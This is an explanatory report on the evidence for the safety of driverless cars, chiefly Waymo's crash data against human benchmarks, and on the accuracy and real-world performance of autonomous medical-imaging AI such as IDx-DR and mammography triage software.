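Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there over the same distance, so by the rule of three, Waymo's true rate is probably below 30% of the human rate. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes by the time of the update described in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), and about 1.9 by June. Average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of avoiding a serious crash over the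 distance covered by June, so Atlanta's record alone cannot rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers there.

The same problem arises with deaths. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of no more than one. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. The reduction in serious injuries is encouraging, but the reduction in deaths may not be the same, because fatal crashes may differ from those that cause injuries.

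This could change fairly soon if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If they cut deaths by 80%, they would have nearly a nine in ten chance of causing two deaths or fewer over 570 million miles. A count that low would be enough to show that their rate was below the national one. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that distance in about 18 months.

### What the interval leaves out

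The interval from 85% to 99% accounts only for chance. It treats the 58 crashes expected from human drivers as an exact number, but Waymo estimates that number from police reports, which miss some crashes. Kalra and Paddock add that human driving changes over time. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Waymo (2025) released files labelled with a 2022 benchmark, but the national death rate fell by 18% between 2022 and 2025. If Waymo still uses that benchmark, it may be comparing its cars with human drivers who were more dangerous than today's. Waymo's count of three crashes could also rise, because it marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

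The benchmark is also the average driver rather than a sober professional because, according to Waymo, there are no public figures for taxi drivers' crashes and mileage. But the gap is so large that the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If sober professionals had only 29 serious crashes over this distance, half of Waymo's estimate for average drivers, the reduction would still be between 70% and 98%.

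A more serious limitation is that the results may not hold on other roads. Waymo operates in 15 cities, but the comparison covers five areas, leaves out freeways and includes almost no snow. A regulator can learn little from three crashes on those streets about how the cars would handle a freeway in a blizzard.

The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that researchers usually do the same with other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and that recent driving makes up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the fleet's overall effect, but a passenger's risk depends on the car's current release. At its past rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 0.55 serious crashes in a quarter of 50 million miles. A faulty release that doubled the risk would cause 1.1 on average, and there would be a one in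 three chance of a quarter without any. A good record over 271 million miles therefore gives little assurance that a new release has no serious fault.

Crashes with less severe injuries would reveal such a fault sooner. Waymo has about 34 crashes with any reported injury per 50 million miles, so a rise to 67 would be obvious. But a fault can make rare, severe crashes more likely without affecting the common ones. For example, if a car occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian at night, the total number of injuries might hardly change.

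### Measuring a diagnostic program

Serious errors are easier to study in medicine than in driving because researchers can gather difficult cases in advance. A developer can collect retinal photographs from a thousand people with retinopathy and count how many the program flags, whereas testing a car with real children running into the road would be too dangerous. The medical test requires a reference standard, which is the method used to establish who has a disease. It may be a biopsy, a more detailed scan or the agreement of several specialists.

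Errors in the reference standard distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the specialists who provide the reference miss 10 of them and wrongly diagnose 9 healthy people. They label 99 people as ill, of whom 90 really are. A perfect program would flag those 90 and clear the other 9, so its measured sensitivity would be 91%. A bad program can also look good if it repeats the specialists' mistakes, because the study counts them as correct answers. If only the patients whom a test flags have a biopsy, nobody finds the cases it missed, and its sensitivity looks higher than it is.

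Most developers start with a retrospective test, running the program on stored images. This is fast and cheap, and they can include as many sick patients as they like. But archives often leave out blurred pictures and unusual patients, and developers may choose the score that counts as positive after seeing the correct diagnoses. In a prospective test, researchers fix the program and its settings beforehand and then enrol patients as they arrive at the clinic. The result is closer to how the program will perform in practice, but the test takes much longer if the disease is rare.

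Many such studies ask whether a program is non-inferior to doctors, meaning that it is not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose doctors catch 90% of cases and a regulator accepts a margin of five percentage points. The study must then show that the program's sensitivity is above 85%. If it is really 90%, the number of patients with the disease that the study needs is

0.90 × 0.10 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.05)² ≈ 280.

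Here 1.96 means that a program whose true sensitivity is only 85% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and 0.84 means that a program as good as the doctors has an 80% chance. If one person in ten at the clinic has the disease, the researchers must enrol about 2,800 people. For a cancer that affects one person in 200, they need about 56,000. The calculation assumes that the doctors' sensitivity is exactly 90%, and a study that also has to measure that sensitivity needs more patients.

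Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of patients needed, which gives developers a reason to prefer a wide one. But with a five-point margin, a program could pass while missing up to 15 of every 100 cases instead of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what patients gain in return, such as a test at a clinic with no specialist. Repeated approvals can also lower the standard. If each new program only has to come within five points of the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% in two steps.

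Kalra and Paddock note that regulators could use the same approach for cars. If people accepted cars up to 10% more deadly than human drivers, and the cars were in fact 20% less deadly, their formula would require about 5 billion miles of test driving instead of 11 billion. The requirement is smaller because the standard is lower, and it is still far more than any company has driven without a human at the wheel.

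A program can be accurate without making patients healthier. A patient with retinopathy gains nothing from a correct referral if she never sees the specialist or if her stage of the disease has no effective treatment. Some programs may also find small cancers that would never have caused harm, and these patients are treated unnecessarily. To measure the benefit, researchers have to assign patients at random to care with or without the program and compare their health. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 patients would lose their sight within five years, and the program would reduce this to 8. With the same error limits as before, the trial would need about 35,000 people in each group. Medical studies can therefore measure accuracy well before anyone knows whether patients benefit. In driving, researchers can measure harm directly by counting injury crashes, but the most serious crashes are so rare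 that counting enough of them takes a long time.

### When counting is too slow

Someone has to decide whether a new car or software release is safe enough before it has driven any miles in public, so the decision must rest on other evidence. Simulation is the fastest source, because a company can replay a dangerous situation thousands of times with small changes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also uses simulation to compare its cars with a sober, attentive driver, which crash statistics do not allow.

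The main criticism is that a simulation contains only the hazards its designers put into it, and other road users behave only as the designers expect. The Chandler test also cannot show whether the software would cause crashes that a person would not, because human drivers caused all the crashes it used.

Near misses on real roads, such as sudden braking or passing very close to a cyclist, are far more common than crashes. Counting them can help estimate the crash rate if the two rise and fall together, but that relationship may be different for machines than for human drivers. A tired human may brake hard at the last moment, which leaves a clear record of a near miss. A car whose software never detects a pedestrian does not brake, and if the pedestrian jumps clear, the car's own data may show no sign of a near miss.

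In a scenario test, engineers recreate a specific situation on a closed track or in a computer simulation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. These tests are good for exposing known weaknesses and checking that a repair worked. But nobody can list every situation in advance, and developers may tune a car to the tests they know about. A few successful runs also prove little, because by the rule of three, a car must pass the same test about 300 times in a row to show that it fails less than 1% of the time.

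A safety case combines all this evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, sets out what such an argument should address but does not prescribe a single test that a car must pass. Waymo's safety case starts from the claim that there is no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down into hazards, decides what result would be acceptable for each, and compares the evidence with those limits before release. After release, crash rates provide a check on the argument. In 2023, when the fleet had driven 7.1 million miles, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues called the crash results in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* a "directional" indicator to use alongside other methods in a safety case.

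The usual objection to safety cases is that the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence for a product it wants to release. An independent reviewer can challenge weak evidence but may overlook the same hazard as the company. Waymo says it evaluates every new release against its safety criteria, yet its August 2025 release still reached the road with the school bus fault.

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies as a step between testing and widespread use. Waymo's cars average roughly 1,000 miles a week each, so a pilot with 100 of them would cover about 5 million miles in a year. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 20 injury crashes over that distance, but only one with a serious injury or death. A year's pilot could therefore show a large reduction in injuries, but not whether the cars caused fewer deaths.

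## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Most of what researchers know about driverless cars on public roads comes from Waymo. Every operator in the United States must report its crashes to NHTSA under a rule called the Standing General Order, but none has to report how far its cars drive. Waymo is the only company that publishes its mileage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation.

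Crash counts mean little without mileage. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), but it also had many more cars on the road in 2025. Across its fleet, the rate of reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. That fall is also hard to interpret because the reporting rule changed in 2025. Before then, a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

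### Building a fair comparison

Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report it even then. Waymo reports far smaller bumps. In 41% of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares its cars with human drivers only on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, which people are more likely to report.

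NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Correcting for this means dividing the recorded injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, because nobody has a good estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported.

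The comparison must also use human drivers on similar roads in similar vehicles. Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that his team limits the human data to passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Human crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the public mileage figures are annual averages.

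A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right kind of benchmark. Using the first would overstate Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers' by about 70%.

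The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, so a company cannot improve its record by blaming other people. If a lorry runs into a Waymo car at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo, just as it would against a human driver. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or in which nothing touched it, even if the car may have contributed. The police data for human drivers leave out the same kinds of vehicles, so the comparison is even, but a car that forces two others to collide can go uncounted.

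### Waymo's results to June 2026

The latest results, which Waymo released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
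| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At these injury rates, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which average human drivers would have had about 1,020. The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, so its margin of error is wider than it appears from the table.

San Francisco has a large influence on the overall reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles, and the city accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, so is the overall reduction. Leaving the city out lowers the reduction from 82% to about 73%.

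The next table breaks down the injury crashes by type, leaving out a few less common types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
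| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians and fewer cyclists, which addresses the worry that driverless cars might protect their passengers by putting people outside at risk.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but can do much less about the car behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS release, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars only 40% less often. The 40% reduction is also evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars cause these crashes by braking for no reason, because if they often did so,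 other drivers would hit them from behind more than usual.

The federal crash reports show the same pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* looked at rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

The results have been fairly stable as the mileage has grown. Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes at 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% at 271.3 million. Their later peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than among human drivers. But the paper did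 not list rear-end crashes as significantly reduced, and it took more driving to establish the 48% reduction in them.

### What outsiders found

IIHS did its own count of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and events that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 crashes across all operators. They read the description of each one and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

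Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The weak point of the IIHS method is the judgement about which crashes a person would have reported. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, police were involved in 16% of the crashes that IIHS considered too minor to report. If all of those police-involved crashes should have counted, and Waymo's crashes were typical, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2 per million miles. That would still be 50% below the human rate, instead of 68%.

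The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin. Waymo had driven few miles in Austin by the end of 2024. It has since driven 21 million there, with an injury crash rate 84% below its benchmark, so the early result was probably chance or a problem that Waymo fixed. The San Francisco result is harder to explain, because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the gap may be smaller because police are inconsistent about which crashes they record. If police there record few minor crashes, human drivers look safer than they are.

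Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on the police. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A second study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims are also some evidence of fault, because people bring them against the party they hold responsible. But Waymo took part in the research, so this research is less independent than the IIHS study.

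### Objections to the figures

Waymo analyses its own safety and profits from a good result, so its analysis may be biased. It replies that the crash reports are public, that anyone can download its data and repeat the calculation, and that its methods have passed peer review. Its close agreement with IIHS on injury crashes is a better answer, but an incomplete one, because IIHS took its mileage data from Waymo and its crash descriptions from the operators.

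Those descriptions may not be neutral. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* used a language model to identify, from the operators' accounts, which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Waymo also chooses which results to feature. In 2025, it removed police-reported crashes from its safety page, saying that it wanted to focus on more severe outcomes and that California's police data had problems. The results remain available for download. Waymo's reasons are plausible, but its advantage is also smaller on police-reported crashes.

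Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record* (2026). Both Waymo's data and the human benchmark exclude them, so the comparison is still fair for surface streets. TechSpot notes that highways usually have lower crash rates, so human drivers set a harder standard there. Early signs on freeways are not all good, since Waymo has already recalled thousands of cars for entering freeway construction zones.

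Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and safety features. To account for this, the larger Swiss Re study compared Waymo with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against this group, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims instead of 88%, and 90% fewer injury claims instead of 92%. The age of the cars people drive therefore explains very little of the gap.

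Empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes, because a driverless taxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, someone was injured in 66% of those with human drivers, 44% of those with occupied driverless cars and 14% of those with empty ones.

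This benefit is real for the public, because a crash with fewer people in it injures fewer people, but it doesn't help a passenger, who wants to know how safe the car is with her inside. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied, and their crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied crashes in that study, Waymo's injury rate would have been about 1.04 per million miles, which is 72% below the benchmark instead of 82%. The estimate is rough, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and speed.

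Critics can combine this correction with two others, leaving out San Francisco and not adjusting for unreported human crashes. Together, the three would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes to about 38%. That is harsher than the evidence warrants, since people certainly leave some injury crashes unreported. The airbag results, which these corrections barely affect, also suggest that the true reduction is much larger. Waymo does not adjust them for underreporting, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and leaving out San Francisco only changes the reduction in airbag crashes from 82% to 81%.

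Empty trips also add traffic. But Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced to cause as many injury crashes as human drivers.

Waymo's crash figures leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. Austin's city government keeps an online record of incidents involving driverless cars, which listed 31 in 2026 by the time of a report in the Dallas Observer (2026). In two of them, a car failed to stop for a school bus. The newspaper also describes a video, from around the time of a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March, of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near the scene. Waymo points out that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but the data don't include patients who wait longer for an ambulance.

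Crash rates put an upper limit on the harm such behaviour can be causing. If Waymo's cars regularly endangered pedestrians, they would probably have injured them more than seven times in 271.3 million miles. But driving past a stopped school bus can be very dangerous even if it almost never ends in a crash, so a low crash rate is no reason for a regulator to ignore it.

### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

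The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo car had stopped at a red light when another car hit it from behind, according to the website Humanoid Liability. The collision involved at least five other vehicles and killed one person and an animal. Neither a human nor a machine driver could have done much about it from the Waymo's position.

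The second happened in Arizona later that year, when a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo car and was thrown into the road. The collision seems to have been the motorcyclist's error, but to rule out that the car contributed, investigators would need to know what it did in the seconds before, such as whether it braked suddenly.

The third was in Dallas in August 2026. A man was crossing the street outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, based on information released by the company and the police, that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down. It is an open question whether the best possible driver would have seen the first collision coming and stopped in time.

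The first two crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles, and they are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's results. If so, other people caused most of its worst crashes. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for the count of deaths to show that they are less deadly than human drivers, but the circumstances are encouraging, because none of the three crashes looks like a failure to see or avoid someone in plain view.

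However, Waymo's cars have hit people directly. In January 2026, one struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

### One company or a whole technology

Other driverless cars could be much safer than Waymo's or much worse. Cruise, a General Motors company, once ran driverless taxis alongside Waymo's in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated 14.1 crashes per million miles there for Waymo and about 60 for Cruise. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, and many of the crashes were minor. But both had to report crashes under the same rules, so differences in counting probably don't explain the fourfold gap.

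Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 18 crashes in California in 2026 by early October. Without knowing how many miles its cars drove there, nobody outside the company can tell how its crash rate compares with Waymo's. The rate was about the same as Waymo's if they drove three million miles, but ten times as high if they drove 300,000.

Even if Tesla published its robotaxis' mileage, their crash rate would look better than it should beside a human benchmark that covers the whole day, because they don't run late at night, when human drivers crash most. According to the Los Angeles Times, they stopped running in Austin at 10 p.m. until the company extended the hours to 11 p.m. in October 2026. Elon Musk said that the main obstacle to running later was the risk of hitting pets that are hard to see in the dark. Waymo's results don't show how safe Tesla's robotaxis are, because the hardware is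 different. Waymo and Zoox use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and Tesla does not. Tesla's much larger record with supervised driver assistance doesn't show how safe the robotaxis are either, since a person was responsible for the driving.

Even studies of the whole industry are mostly about Waymo. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Waymo accounts for 79% of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 under a broad definition and 99.8% under a strict one. When the study excluded Waymo, the remaining companies' cars were still much less likely to strike another vehicle from behind than to be struck. This hints that careful following is common to these systems, but it doesn't show how often the cars crash. The federal reports also don't cover driverless taxis in China, which are outside NHTSA's authority.

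William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best of the technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can say the same of the industry as a whole. The evidence supports him. Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries per mile than average drivers on the surface streets of the cities where it has driven most, and independent researchers have confirmed this. This shows that a driverless car can reach that standard in good weather on familiar streets, but a city considering another company's cars needs evidence about those cars.

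## What does the record of AI that reads medical images show?

IDx-DR is the clearest example in medicine of a program that decides alone. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. The company reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

### From photograph to result

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. An algorithm then checks whether the four pictures show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they aren't, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the pupils with drops and has up to three more tries. If the pictures are still too poor, the program reports insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis.

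If the pictures are good enough, the program looks for the same signs of damage that a doctor would, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding, and fatty deposits from leaking vessels. Each sign has its own detector, and IDx trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result for the patient, either "more than mild retinopathy" or not. This takes a few seconds.

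### The 2017 trial

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the program on people with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. They enrolled 900 patients at ten American primary care practices between January and July 2017. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye before operated the system after four hours of training.

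For the reference standard, specialist photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retinas to measure their thickness. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the program's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor held the software and the results until the data were final, so the company could not change either.

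Both the program and the readers produced a result for 819 patients. Of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, the program flagged 173 and missed 25. Of the 621 without it, the program cleared 556 and wrongly flagged 65. That gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The official figures are 87.2% and 90.7%. The researchers adjusted the specificity because they had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar midway through the trial to find enough cases.

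The program flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease. It could not read the pictures of 33 (about 4%) of the 852 patients the experts had graded. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so patients with unreadable pictures still need follow-up.

Abràmoff and colleagues say the sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%. But the 95% interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. Another 40 patients had no complete expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

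A program that misses one case in eight may still do better than a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examined patients' eyes directly and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an eye doctor's exam is less reliable than most patients would assume.

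An almost identical version of the program had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop to 87% in the trial. In the laboratory, the experts judged the same photographs as the program, so damage outside the frame did not count as a miss. The trial also used ordinary clinic staff as photographers and enrolled patients as they came in. A buyer who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected 3 misses per 100 cases instead of 13.

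### How often a positive result is right

The trial's rounded figures, 87% and 91%, give very different results in clinics where the disease is common and clinics where it is rare. The table shows the results for 1,000 people.

| | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 240 | 50 |
| Cases the program flags | 209 | 44 |
| False alarms | 68 | 86 |
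| Chance that a positive result is right | 75% | 34% |
| Cases the program misses | 31 | 6 |
| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 4.3% | 0.7% |

About 24% of the patients in the trial had the disease, partly because the researchers recruited extra people with high blood sugar. Among the 500 patients who joined in the ordinary way, the share was 19%. It might be closer to 5% at a clinic whose patients keep their diabetes under good control.

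When the disease is rare, most of the program's positive results are wrong, and specialists have to examine about three people to find one case, which wastes appointments. But patients with negative results are safer, with less than a 1% chance of having the disease. Only negative results take effect without a further check, so the program is better suited to deciding alone in a clinic where few patients are ill.

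### Results outside the trial

In ordinary use, the program fails to give a result much more often than it did in the trial. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested it on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021. To imitate a busy clinic, they used no eye drops and did not let staff retake pictures the program had rejected. Only 555 patients, or 63%, got a diagnosis. Staff could not take usable pictures of 92 patients, and the program rejected the pictures of another 228.

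Failures were more common among older people. Patients who got a result averaged 46 years old, while those whose pictures the program rejected averaged 61. Cataracts and narrow pupils both made failure more likely. Failures also varied by operator. One nurse failed to get any pictures from 16% of her patients, while another failed with only 3%. One medical student's rejection rate fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

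This test was harsher than the American trial, whose procedure allowed both retakes and drops. But some American clinics also skip the drops. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists a US study in which IDx-DR could not grade 35% of images taken without drops.

When the program did give a diagnosis in the German hospital, it rated the disease as less severe than the ophthalmologist did, the dangerous kind of error, in only 4.8% of patients. It rated the disease as more severe in 41%. The European version sorts patients into four grades, so some of these errors, such as calling a healthy eye mildly diseased, would not change the outcome for an American patient, who would be sent home either way. Hunfeld and colleagues still concluded that a doctor should supervise the program,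 mainly because of its false alarms.

### Whether patients reach a specialist

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether patients act on a referral. The researchers randomly assigned 164 people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, either to an examination by the program at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor, with some education about why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the first group had their eyes examined, but only 18 of the 82 in the second group did so within six months.

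The program flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but those patients had no abnormal result to worry them, so the two percentages describe people in different situations. About as many patients saw an eye doctor in each group, 16 and 18. All 16 had a positive result from the program, while none of the 18 turned out to have the disease.

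Many of the positive results were probably wrong. A retina specialist who reviewed the pictures put the program's specificity at 78.9% and its sensitivity at 100%, which would mean that only about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease. The FDA has not cleared the program for people under 22. This trial is some evidence that regulators should not assume the adult figures apply to children.

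Leigh and colleagues pooled this trial with five other studies of AI eye screening. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to follow up a referral when the screening used AI (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03). Leigh and colleagues rate the evidence as low-certainty because the studies differed widely and several clinics introduced phone calls or text reminders at the same time as the AI. In a Rwandan trial that tested the effect of faster results, AI examined every patient, but the researchers told some the result immediately and others three to five days later. Of those told immediately, 51.5% followed up, compared with 39.6% of the rest. Much of the benefit seems to come from speed, so a human grader who gave results on the spot might achieve the same.

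The program may also reach people who usually go without care. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults whom clinics at Johns Hopkins had referred to its eye institute. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that African Americans made up 64.9% of the 393 patients who came through the program, compared with 44.4% of those referred by doctors. Some of that gap could reflect which patients had access to the program. The association remained after Leong and colleagues adjusted for social and medical differences, but they call the analysis exploratory.

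Neither study measured whether patients kept their sight. Michael Abràmoff, an investor in Digital Diagnostics and one of its directors, co-authored both, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### Few programs decide alone

Two other autonomous eye-screening systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives EyeArt a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of 88%, and AEYE-DS a sensitivity of 92% to 93%, with a result for more than 99% of patients. These trial results look better than IDx-DR's, but each company tested its program on its own group of patients, so the differences may come from the patients or the reference standard. IDx-DR's own drop from 97% to 87% shows how much these can matter.

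The three are exceptions. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and most of them assist a clinician who makes the decision. The evidence for this kind of use is strongest in breast screening.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Many countries are short of radiologists, and nearly all mammograms show no cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual two readers or to reading with a program called Transpara.

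In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe how the sorting worked. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

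For risk scores of 8 and above, Transpara could circle suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to read the image before turning on the circles. The software failed on 342 examinations, which were then read in the usual way.

The table combines these results with the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. The numbers of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

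| | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

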